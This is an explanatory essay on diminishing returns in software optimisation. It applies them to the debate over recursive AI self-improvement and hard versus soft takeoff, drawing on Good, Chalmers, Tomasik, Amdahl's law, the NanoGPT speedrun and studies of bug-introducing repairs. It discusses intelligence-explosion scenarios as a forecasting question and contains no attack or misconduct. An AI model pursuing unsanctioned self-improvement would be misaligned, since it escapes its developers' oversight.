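# Diminishing returns in software and optimisation: why the last increments of performance are costly

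## What diminishing returns means, and the argument drawn from it

Diminishing returns is a pattern in which each further unit of effort yields a smaller gain than the one before. Programmers meet it when they try to make a working program faster or more reliable. For example, the first week of work may halve the running time, while the tenth saves one per cent. In software, this often happens because some parts of a program are hard to improve, changes introduce new faults, checking for those faults takes longer as the program grows, and developers run out of small changes that help.

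The pattern matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence because AI systems are software, and AI companies already use them to help write and test their successors. If an AI system can improve its successor, the pace of progress depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Since the 1960s, some writers have expected runaway acceleration. Others expect the ordinary problems of large software projects to slow such a system down.

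### How the answer depends on the scale

Whether returns diminish depends on how performance is measured. Suppose a program that labels medical scans gets 90% of them right, a year of work raises this to 99%, and a second year raises it to 99.9%. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points in the first year and 0.9 in the second, so returns measured this way fell by a factor of ten. But returns did not diminish if they are measured by the proportion of errors removed, because errors per thousand scans fell from 100 to 10 in the first year and from 10 to 1 in the second. The second year's work would prevent, on average, fewer than one mistake a year at a clinic with fifty scans a year, but 9,000 at a health service with a million.

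Whether returns diminish also depends on how effort is measured. A field that gains one point a year while its budget doubles every year has constant returns per year but steeply diminishing returns per dollar.

Intelligence is a harder case, because it has no agreed unit. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) analysed whether machines could improve themselves far beyond human level. He conceded that an argument for explosive growth that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore accepted only measures that fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence. People can still dispute which measures fit, because they find it easier to rank minds than to say how far apart they are.

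### Three curves

Performance does not always level off when gains shrink. The table compares three curves in an invented example, with performance rounded. On the power law curve, quadrupling the effort always doubles performance. On the curve that approaches a ceiling, each unit of effort closes half the remaining distance to 100. The S-curve starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off at 100.

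| Units of effort | Power law | Approach to a ceiling | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 75 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 94 | 14 |
| 8 | 28 | 99.6 | 72 |
| 16 | 40 | 100 | 99.8 |
| 256 | 160 | 100 | 100 |

The power law shows diminishing returns throughout, yet it passes 100 at the hundredth unit and keeps rising. The curve that approaches a ceiling does far better early on but then levels off. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of machine intelligence), gave a software example of a ceiling. For a given task on given hardware, some program is the most efficient possible. A program with a quarter of that efficiency can double it only twice.

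The S-curve is hard to forecast because, as *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out, its first half looks just like exponential growth. Someone who saw only the first three rows of the S-curve column could reasonably predict a score in the hundreds by the eighth unit. The essay's example is Facebook, whose early research spending on core features had a huge payoff, while the tens of billions of dollars it later spent on the "metaverse" brought little.

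### Terms from software and from AI

A *bug* is a fault in a program that makes it behave wrongly under some conditions. For example, a calendar program may work every day until 29 February. A *regression* is something that worked before a change and fails after it, as when a developer speeds up the calendar's search box and the reminders stop arriving. Programmers guard against both with a *test suite*, a set of checks they run on the program. The calendar's test suite might contain 500 sample appointments, each with a reminder due at a known time.

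Engineers often picture possible designs as points on a *landscape*, where the height of each point is the design's performance. If the designs are school timetables, those with fewer clashes are higher. *Hill climbing* searches for a better design by making small changes, such as swapping two lessons, and keeping only those that improve performance. It can end at a *local optimum*, or false summit, which is a design that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. For example, any swap in a timetable might add a clash, even though a timetable drawn up from scratch would have fewer.

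Current AI systems have two parts, which engineers change in different ways. The *weights* are the numbers inside a neural network, which are learned in training rather than written by hand; a language model has billions of them. The *harness* is the ordinary code around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and search, such as a script that runs the model's proposed code and returns any error message to it. *Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which an AI system improves the system that makes the next improvement. For example, a model might devise a better training method, which its developers use to train a successor that devises an even better one.

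### The argument, step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the engineering case against runaway self-improvement runs as follows:

1. Changes to a large program create bugs and regressions, so part of the later effort goes into repairs.
2. The work of testing grows with the complexity of the program.
3. Search by small improvements ends at a local optimum.
4. For these reasons, engineers pay more for each further gain in a mature system.
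5. An AI system that improves itself is a large, complex piece of engineering and meets the same difficulties.
6. Its improvements will therefore come more and more slowly.

Engineers can check the first two premises against the records of real projects. The third is partly true by definition, because pure hill climbing stops wherever no small change helps. But how far below the best design it stops, and how often engineers restrict themselves to small changes, are empirical questions. The fourth step generalises from human projects.

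The fifth step is an inference from human engineering to AI, and records of human projects cannot establish it by themselves. On an ordinary project, the program grows while the team's ability stays roughly the same. In recursive self-improvement, the engineer improves along with the product. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that difficulty grows faster than the ability to deal with it. Someone could accept everything up to the fifth step and still expect acceleration. Another weakness is that the evidence comes from hand-written code, so it applies directly to a harness but much less obviously to weights.

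*Why AI may not foom* comes close to the second premise when it breaks a programmer's work into eight subtasks, from choosing a feature to working out a repair. Three of them are finding bugs, tracing their causes and fixing them, and an AI that wrote code instantly would still have to do those. The essay also argues that progress can slow even without bugs, because a sensible developer makes the easiest and most fruitful improvements first and leaves the harder or less fruitful ones for later.

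### Good's explosion and Chalmers's obstacle

The argument is a reply to an older one by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage.

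Good's passage contains no quantities. If a machine designed a successor one per cent better than itself, that successor designed one half a per cent better, and so on, the machines would fit his description of machines that design better machines, but no explosion would follow. A post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) disputes the word "unquestionably" on this ground. In chess, extra computation adds less and less playing strength. If machine design is similar, and intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a time T it has grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The post's author found this very plausible but did not claim to know it.

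Good's conclusion needs something like what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers listed ways in which this thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, greater intelligence might not make for better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. He thought diminishing returns were "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to an intelligence explosion.

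The decline in his example is more severe than it looks. Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving for ever, multiply out to a total improvement of about 21%. If the gains shrink slightly more slowly, with the nth generation gaining 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the total has no upper limit, although doubling the starting level takes about 620 generations. Shrinking gains therefore stop progress only if they shrink fast enough.

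Chalmers nevertheless expected the thesis to hold well enough. He argued that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10%, and he pointed to how much more Alan Turing designed than an average person could. This is thin evidence, because Turing worked when computing was new and the largest discoveries were still available, and a believer in diminishing returns says those conditions will not last. Chalmers had a better answer to the problem of local optima. The space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions, and so an enormous number of paths upward. A designer can also practise "hill-leaping", which means spotting a promising distant region and going straight there. He added that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

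Two years of debate did not resolve the matter. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries and said he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his case might largely depend on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of exponentially shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulated a minimum step for every generation. That reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real systems can keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, who could teach better ones still, leading to a teaching explosion. He doubted that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better, and suspected that the limits of the brain would bring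 diminishing returns. A defender of Good's argument therefore has to explain why designing AI is different from teaching in this respect.

### Tomasik's essay and his plot

Brian Tomasik brought four years' experience as a software engineer at Microsoft to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay he wrote largely in 2014 and revised later. The essay argues that a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms society gradually and in many places at once, is more likely than a "hard takeoff", in which one system rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own.

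Tomasik thought two equations lay behind many arguments for an intelligence explosion. While humans build AI, its intelligence I grows at a constant rate, dI/dt = c, but once AI designs itself, dI/dt = kI and growth becomes exponential. He saw no good reason for the second equation, because problems may get harder and systems may become so complicated that small improvements take a long time. He also noted that engineers usually find it easier to improve something far less intelligent than themselves than something equally intelligent, and a self-improving AI would always face the harder task.

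Tomasik drew his evidence from software engineering. He cited "No Silver Bullet", in which the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that no single development promised even a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. Brooks's estimates of how often repairs create new bugs also support the first premise above. Tomasik cited Wirth's law, the observation that software slows down more quickly than hardware speeds up, as a reminder of how quickly complexity can grow. He also noted that start-ups can innovate faster than large companies partly because they have less legacy software, the old code that an organisation must keep working.

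These observations are evidence against a sudden leap from one or two insights, which is the idea Tomasik was disputing. They are weaker evidence against steady accumulation, since ten successive annual gains of 26% produce a tenfold improvement without any single breakthrough. Tomasik himself thought the difference in speed between digital and biological minds was a stronger case for an explosion, because even if progress became slow per year of machine thought, it could be very fast per calendar year. Change would then be rapid despite diminishing returns per unit of effort, at least for as long as the supply of machine effort grew.

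On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik also plotted 23 people's views on takeoff speed against rough estimates of their years in commercial software as of 2014. Those with more experience tended to expect a slow takeoff. The programmer Matt Mahoney, with 30 years of paid work, denied that recursive self-improvement offered any shortcut, and Dean Horak, with 37, expected AI to arrive incrementally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a hard takeoff, had about two and a half years, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom apparently had none. The exceptions included Bill Gates, who agreed that human-level AI would become extremely powerful very quickly, and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, who thought rapid and unanticipated jumps very unlikely.

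Tomasik warned that the sample was not at all random, since it consisted mainly of people whose views he already knew, and that the comparison does not prove which side is right. He doubted that experience beyond a few years adds much insight. Some of the data were guesses: he cut Gates's 33 years at Microsoft to about 20 to allow for time spent on business, and inferred Elon Musk's view of takeoff from Musk's general alarm. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told him that people close to a subject can miss the big picture. The comparison is further complicated because, by Tomasik's account, the hard-takeoff camp was generally younger and belonged to different organisations. The plot is very weak evidence about AI, but it does show that scepticism about fast takeoff was common among people who had built large systems.

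For comparison, Tomasik cited a survey that asked experts how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans in most professions within two years and within thirty years of reaching human level. The median answers were 10% and 75%, so most of the experts doubted a sudden jump but still expected machines to greatly surpass humans within a generation.

### Later versions

The argument has changed little since then. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* revives the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who held that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen cited patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900, though patent counts are a loose proxy for progress in any one technology. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that easy discoveries run out, and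 expects this to affect AI researchers as it does human ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counters that feedback from automated research could outweigh diminishing returns, and treats whether it would as an empirical question.

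## Why a program gets harder to speed up

When an engineer makes one part of a program faster, the other parts take as long as before, so they make up a larger share of the running time. Further work on the same part then saves less and less time, even if the engineer makes no mistakes and never runs out of ideas.

### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the argument at a conference in 1967, and engineers now use it as a formula. Take the original running time as 1. Let f be the share of that time spent in the part that the engineer improves, and let s be the factor by which that part becomes faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − f, and the improved part now takes f/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

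speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and spends 90 of them in one part, so f = 0.9. Making that part ten times faster cuts its time to 9 seconds and the program's to 19, a speed-up of 5.3. Making it a hundred times faster cuts the program's time to 10.9 seconds, a speed-up of 9.2. Even if the part took no time, the other 10 seconds would remain, so improving this part can't make the program more than ten times faster. The first tenfold improvement saves 81 seconds and the second saves 8.1, although the second may be just as hard to achieve.

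The ceiling of 10 assumes that nobody can shorten the remaining 10 seconds and that the amount of work stays the same. In practice, an engineer who has reached 19 seconds would work on those 10 next, since they are now more than half of the total. John Gustafson also pointed out in 1988 that people often use a more powerful computer to take on a larger problem. For example, a weather program on 100 processors might spend 10 seconds reading data on one processor and 90 seconds calculating on all of them. A single processor would need 9,010 seconds for the same forecast, so the larger machine is about 90 times faster.

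The law also applies to organisations. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how it uses its Claude models to develop AI, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that human review of that code had become a new bottleneck. If writing code took 60% of a project's time and review and planning took the rest, instant code-writing would make the project at most 2.5 times faster.

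### Profiling

Engineers use a profiler to record how long a program spends in each of its parts. They usually start by speeding up the slowest part because, by Amdahl's law, that offers the largest possible saving.

Speeding up the slowest part of a program first produces diminishing returns. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, with 60 in one part and 2 in each of twenty others. Making the large part ten times faster saves 54 seconds, so the program now takes 46. Making one of the small parts ten times faster then saves only 1.8 seconds, or 4%. To halve the running time again, the engineer would have to make thirteen of the small parts ten times faster. Each may need its own idea, and each change could introduce a bug.

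### From Python to tuned code

Matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third, is one example of these gains in practice. Charles Leiserson and colleagues used it in their 2020 paper *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*. The figures below come from MIT's course on performance engineering, and Gu, in *Algorithm Engineering*, traces them to a dissertation by Tao Schardl. The last column compares each version's speed with the machine's theoretical maximum.

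| Version | Running time (seconds) | Seconds saved | Times faster than the version before | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,041.67 | – | – | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 18,654 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,155.77 | 1,232 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| Reordered loops | 177.68 | 978 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.63 | 123 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 52 | 18 | 5.4% |
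| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 12.6% |
| Vectorisation by the compiler | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 41.7% |

The first two changes replace a slow programming language with faster ones. Reordering the loops makes the program read numbers in the order they are stored in memory. Parallel loops share the work among the processor's cores, and divide-and-conquer splits the grids into blocks small enough to fit in the processor's fastest memory. Vectorisation makes one instruction act on several numbers at once. All the versions do the same multiplications and additions, but the last is about 53,000 times faster than the first.

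Each change saved fewer seconds than the one before. The speedup ratios did not fall steadily, since the largest (18 times) came from the fifth of the eight changes, which put idle processor cores to use. The last three changes each made the program less than twice as fast. The final version runs at 41.7% of peak speed, so it can become at most 2.4 times faster on the same machine with the same arithmetic. FastCode (2024) notes that this version is competitive with Intel's professionally engineered library, which took 0.41 seconds.

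The table shows how much faster an ordinary program can be made. It doesn't show how gains related to effort on a real project, because the order of the steps is partly a teacher's choice.

### What compilers add

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, and can speed up the code in the process. Scott's *On Proebsting's Law* reports that in 1998 Todd Proebsting observed that better compilers double the performance of typical programs only once every 18 years, which is about 4% a year. The number of components on a chip would grow between 512 and 4,096 times over the same period if it doubled every 18 to 24 months, as Gordon Moore had observed. A 2022 blog post, also called *On Proebsting's Law*, quotes Proebsting's conclusion that research on programming languages might do better to concentrate on programmers' productivity.

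Proebsting's estimate is evidence of low returns but not of diminishing ones, because the gain stays at about 4% a year and the estimate doesn't measure the researchers' effort. It also applies to typical programs, whereas the matrix example multiplies grids of numbers, which is regular, repetitive work that compilers handle well. As a result, the two steps that rely on the compiler together made that program about six times faster.

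### Replacing the algorithm

The main exception to diminishing returns is a new algorithm, a different method of computing the same answer. Suppose a program looks for a name in an alphabetical list of a million by reading from the top. It checks half a million names on average. An engineer could tune this code for weeks and perhaps make it several times faster. If the program instead checks the middle name, discards the half that cannot contain the name it wants, and repeats the process on the other half, it needs at most 20 checks.

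The fast method's advantage grows with the size of the problem. For a billion names, the slow method needs 500 million checks on average and the fast one needs at most 30. In MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve*, the researcher Neil Thompson says that better algorithms become substantially more important than better hardware as problems reach billions or trillions of data points.

Matrix multiplication has had such a change too. The usual method needs eight multiplications to combine two two-by-two grids, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A program can apply his method to blocks within blocks, so the saving compounds on larger grids. Researchers have since used methods of this kind to run faster than Intel's library. The limit of 2.4 times above therefore holds only for programs that do the usual arithmetic.

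Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, measured how often such improvements happen in families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem. Their sample covered 113 families, drawn from 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 research papers, according to VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware*. Around half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough that people could use them in new ways. For problems of moderate size, improvements in 30% to 43% of families had helped users at least as much as better hardware had.

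An engineer who hits a bottleneck therefore cannot count on a better algorithm, but the chance of finding one is high enough to make it worth looking. The gains vary so much between families that an average would hide this. Algorithm research also seems to have slowed. According to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, researchers discovered 25 new families in the 1970s and improved 30% of those already known, and both rates fell in later decades. This may be because researchers had already found the easy improvements, or because they turned to approximate algorithms, which give up exact answers for speed.

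Amdahl's law still limits the speedup from a new algorithm. If searching a list took 90% of a program's time, even an instant search would make the program only ten times faster. But on larger problems the slow part often takes a larger share of the time, perhaps 99.9%, and eliminating it could then make the program up to 1,000 times faster.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan founded in 2024, provides better evidence about effort over time than the examples so far. Contestants train a small language model, with about 124 million weights, until it predicts text to a fixed standard. They all use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same data, and the fastest time wins. Each new record builds on the published code of the one before.

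*Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's own page, lists times for the first 41 records. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Wang (2026) reported that Recursive set a further record in June 2026, cutting the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.34 seconds. The table gives averages calculated from these figures. The percentages are compound rates, so applying each one once per record in its row gives that row's total reduction.

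| Records | Period | Time in minutes, before and after | Seconds saved per record | Per cent saved per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 | June–October 2024 | 45 to 13.1 | 383 | 22 |
| 7–11 | October–November 2024 | 13.1 to 7.2 | 71 | 11 |
| 12–16 | November–December 2024 | 7.2 to 3.80 | 41 | 12 |
| 17–21 | December 2024–January 2025 | 3.80 to 2.93 | 10 | 5 |
| 22–31 | May–September 2025 | 3.01 to 2.66 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
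| 32–41 | September–October 2025 | 2.66 to 2.35 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 42–77 | October 2025–March 2026 | 2.35 to 1.43 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Latest reported | June 2026 | 1.33 to 1.29 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

(The time rises between records 21 and 22 because the organisers changed the timing rules and the underlying software.)

The time saved per record fell about 200-fold within a year and has stayed near 2 seconds since. The percentage saved fell from 22% to just over 1% and then stopped falling. Records 22 to 77 saved between 1% and 1.5% each on average. The June 2026 record saved 3%, but a single record cannot establish a new trend.

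Progress per month even sped up. The 20 records between late May and late October 2025 cut the time by 22%, and the 36 records in the next five months or so cut it by 39%. Contestants were setting records more often, while each record cut the time by about the same percentage as before.

More frequent records may simply mean that more people, or more computers, were trying. The table counts only successes, and as METR points out, nobody sees the ideas that failed. One measure of the effort involved comes from Prime Intellect, an AI company that had coding agents work on a version of the contest scored by the number of training steps. The agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to get from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a gain of 2%. They were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to find new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.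 There is no matching figure for the early records, so this result shows that a late gain takes a lot of computing, but not how quickly the amount needed rose.

The later records fit the pattern expected from profiling, with the remaining time spread over many small parts. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 improvements from 2025, each worth between half a second and 4 seconds. Fixed overheads also matter more as runs get shorter. One second spent loading data was 0.04% of the original 45 minutes, but it is 1.3% of 77 seconds.

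Some large gains came from outside the contest. Record 12 saved 30%, more than any of the six records before it. According to METR, the contestant had essentially switched to FlexAttention, a newly released software library for one of the model's main operations. METR traced a 6.7-fold speed-up to techniques that contestants imported from existing papers and libraries, a further threefold speed-up to techniques they adapted, and a further 1.6-fold to ideas they invented. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. As fewer ready-made improvements remained, contestants had to do more original research for each per cent they gained.

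Most of the speed-up came from better training methods. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach used AI models to estimate how many arithmetic operations each record needed, and found that the fall in operations explained nearly all of the fall in time. Everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1. He suggested that the original code was already well tuned in those respects. In the matrix example, by contrast, the arithmetic stayed the same and all of the speed-up came from tuning. Gundlach expects the contest to reach a limit eventually, but thinks training could first become several orders of magnitude more efficient, especially if the rules allowed larger changes to the model's design.

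### Anthropic's task and the slow starting code

Anthropic runs a similar test each time it releases a model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

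The gap between these results also depends on whether it is measured in time saved or relative speed. If the starting code took 100 seconds, Opus 4 would cut it to 33 seconds, the human to 25 and Mythos Preview to just under 2. Mythos Preview would save 31 seconds more than Opus 4, but its code would run 17 times as fast.

Much of the 52-fold speed-up depends on the starting code. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up that large is possible only if the improved parts took up at least 98% of the original running time. If Anthropic had started from the code that the human produces after four to eight hours, the same final program would count as a 13-fold speed-up, and Opus 4's program would be slower than the starting code. The starting point matters even more in the matrix example, where the final version is 53,000 times faster than the Python program, about 3,000 times faster than the first C program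 and 8 times faster than the version with parallel loops.

Anthropic makes the same point in a footnote, warning that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative. Slow starting code can explain why a 52-fold gain was available, but all the models started from the same code, so it cannot explain why one found so much more of that gain than another did eleven months earlier.

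That comparison bears on the engineering argument's missing premise that difficulty grows faster than the ability to deal with it. On this task, ability grew fast enough for the newer model to go far beyond what a skilled person achieves in a day. But the goal and the checks were fixed in advance, and we cannot tell from the multiples how much computation each model used or how close 52 is to the best possible result. The speedrun began with better-tuned code, and dozens of contributors took almost two years to achieve a 31-fold gain.

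## How new features and repairs create bugs

The NanoGPT speedrun uses one short program with one goal. Most programs have many features that share code and data, so a developer who improves one feature can break another. Fixing the damage takes time that could have gone into the next improvement, and the fix can break something else.

### Broken assumptions

Changes often create bugs because one part of a program relies on an assumption about another part. Suppose an online shop stores its prices in pence, and its delivery code waives postage on orders above 5,000. A developer who wants simpler price labels converts the stored prices to pounds. The labels work, but a customer who spends £80 now has to pay postage, because 80 is less than 5,000. The developer did not touch the delivery code and may not know that it exists.

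*Evolutionary Conflict Checking* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes such bugs as conflicts between a new change and existing behaviour. It argues that the risk is higher when developers know little about other people's changes. It also cites a 2011 study of operating system repairs by Zuoning Yin and colleagues, which found that developers make faulty repairs largely because they don't know everything the repair might affect.

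A program may also rely on assumptions about code that another organisation maintains. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (Islam, Pan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the developers of TensorFlow, a library of ready-made code for building neural networks, deleted, renamed or altered 26% of its operations between versions 1.14 and 2.0. A program that used one of those operations could stop working after the upgrade even if its own code had not changed.

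Developers tend to concentrate on the bug they are repairing. *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) examined 72 repairs at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that together introduced 78 security vulnerabilities. Developers discussed the repair's security effects in only 5 of the 72 bug reports. In 34 cases the repair reorganised the code, for example by moving a function from one module (a self-contained part of the program) to another. The developers assumed that automatic tools would catch any vulnerabilities, but such tools helped find only about 30% of them. The study selected repairs that had gone wrong, so it can show how repairs fail but not how often they do.

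### Counting the interactions

A program with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and any pair could in principle conflict. Ten features make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Some bugs appear only when three features are used together. Ten features make 120 groups of three, and a hundred make 161,700.

Each new feature can conflict with every existing one, so the 11th feature has 10 possible conflicts and the 101st has 100. If every pair of features had a 1% chance of conflict, the 11th would add 0.1 conflicts on average and the 101st would add one. Each feature would then take more work to add than the last, even if all of them were equally easy to write.

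In practice, most pairs of features have no connection. Engineers divide a program into modules that communicate only through a small, agreed interface, so that a developer can change one module's internal code without affecting the others. Suppose a program has 100 features in ten modules of ten. There are 45 pairs of features inside each module, or 450 in total, and 45 pairs of modules that might exchange data, so the team has 495 possible connections to consider instead of 4,950. If modules stay at ten features each, a new feature can conflict with at most nine others in its own module, however large the program becomes.

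Ji and colleagues studied how independent changes are in a real program. They took changes from the history of Apache Commons Math, a library of mathematical code, and tried to apply each one to an earlier version of the library. For 62.2% of the changes, they found an earlier version where the change had the same effect on the tests, which suggests that these changes did not depend on the work immediately before them. However, tests can miss a connection between changes, and the researchers' method also uncovered a real bug that had been in the library for a year.

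Modules reduce the number of interactions but do not eliminate them, because two modules with no direct connection may still share memory, a database or a clock. In the shop example, the labels and the delivery code could be in separate modules and still fail, because both read the same stored prices.

### How many repairs a bug takes

Suppose each repair removes one bug and has a probability p of creating a new one. The new bug needs its own repair, which may create another bug, and so on. The average number of repairs needed to get rid of the original bug and everything that follows from it is:

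1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

This comes to 1.25 repairs when p is 0.2, 2 when p is 0.5 and 10 when p is 0.9. If p were 1, the team would never finish.

Bugs created by repairs add more to the time a new feature takes when repair is a larger share of the work. Suppose a feature takes ten days to write and arrives with four bugs, each repair takes a day, and each repair has a probability p of creating another bug. The expected total is 10 + 4/(1 − p) days, which is 15 days when p is 0.2, 18 when p is 0.5 and 50 when p is 0.9.

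If the chance p that a repair creates another bug stays constant, it adds work to development but does not produce diminishing returns. At p = 0.5, the thousandth bug takes two repairs on average, just as the first did. Returns diminish only if, as the program grows, p rises, each new feature brings more bugs, or bugs take longer to find. A rise in p matters much more when p is already high. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the average from 1.25 repairs per bug to 1.43, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it from 5 to 10.

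Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, IBM's operating system for its 1960s mainframes. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he estimated that a repair has a 20% to 50% chance of introducing another bug. On the model above, that means between 1.25 and 2 repairs per bug. This is substantial extra work, but it would not stop a project.

The better evidence for diminishing returns comes from Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman, who studied successive releases of OS/360. The number of modules in the system grew roughly in a straight line, but the number that programmers had to change for each release grew exponentially. This is what one would expect if the system's parts were becoming more entangled as it aged. Lehman later proposed general laws of software evolution, including that a program in use must keep changing to remain useful, and that its complexity increases unless people keep working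 to reduce it. The second law does not include a measure of how much work is enough.

### How often repairs go wrong

Yin and colleagues studied repairs that developers made to four large operating systems after release. According to Braz and colleagues, the study found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the repairs were incorrect and affected users. An incorrect repair may create a new bug or fail to remove the old one completely, and either way someone has to make another repair. In 27% of the incorrect repairs, the developer had never worked on the files before.

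Ranjith Purushothaman and Dewayne Perry (2005) studied the change history of a large telephone-switching system and found that nearly 40% of repairs introduced at least one further fault. One-line changes of any kind, however, had less than a 4% chance of introducing a fault. Size probably explains part of the difference, since a larger change can violate more assumptions, though one-line changes may also be simpler in other ways.

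Islam and colleagues randomly sampled 100 repairs to deep-learning code from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They read the replies to each answer and found that 29 of the repairs had caused a different problem. More than half of the new bugs made the program crash. About a third came from changes to a library, as in the TensorFlow example. Only two of the 29 were of the same type as the bug they replaced, so a programmer who checked only for the original problem would have missed most of them.

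| Source | Repairs | Share that went wrong | Average repairs per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | His general estimate | 20–50% | 1.25–2 |
| Yin and colleagues | Four operating systems | At least 14.8–24.4% | 1.17–1.32 |
| Purushothaman and Perry | Telephone-switching system | Nearly 40% | 1.7 |
| Islam and colleagues | Forum answers on deep-learning code | 29% | 1.4 |

The last column applies the formula 1/(1 − p) to each share. The forum figure is the least reliable guide to professional work because nobody had tested those answers in a finished product, and people may be more likely to reply when something goes wrong. It also concerns the code that builds and trains a neural network, whereas changes to the trained weights cause different kinds of regressions.

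The rates are similar enough to establish the first premise of the engineering argument. But each rate is a single average for one body of code, so we can't tell from them whether repairs go wrong more often as a program grows, and the argument depends on this.

### Larger, busier and older code

Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson (2000) studied telecommunications software from Ericsson and found that large modules did not tend to have more faults per line than small ones. We would expect them to have more if entanglement grows with size. Larger modules had more faults in total mainly because they had more code. A small share of the modules contained most of the faults.

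The same study shows that bug counts can be misleading. The modules with the most faults before release tended to have few afterwards, possibly because testers had examined them more thoroughly and removed the faults they found. Bug counts also depend on how much people use a feature. If a thousand times as many people use a program's search box as its export menu, users will report more bugs in the search box even if the code for both is equally good.

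Recent changes to code predict bugs better than its size does. Nachiappan Nagappan and Thomas Ball (2005) studied code churn, the amount of code that developers add, alter or delete, in Microsoft's Windows Server 2003. Churn predicted bug density well when measured relative to the size of the component, but poorly as an absolute amount. Their measures separated fault-prone components from the rest with 89% accuracy. This fits the idea that changes create bugs, but bad code may also have more churn because it needs more repairs.

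Code does not have to get worse with age. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) sampled up to 30 changes from the history of each of 473 open-source Python projects. It measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent routes through them. Each function's complexity is its number of routes multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. The projects' average score was 0.34, meaning that these functions held about a third of the complexity.

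Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects. It averaged 0.37 in the most popular projects and 0.33 in the least popular, a small difference compared with the variation within each group. Erosion is not a count of bugs, but these histories suggest that Lehman's "unless" matters, because many teams keep the structure of their code roughly stable while they go on changing it.

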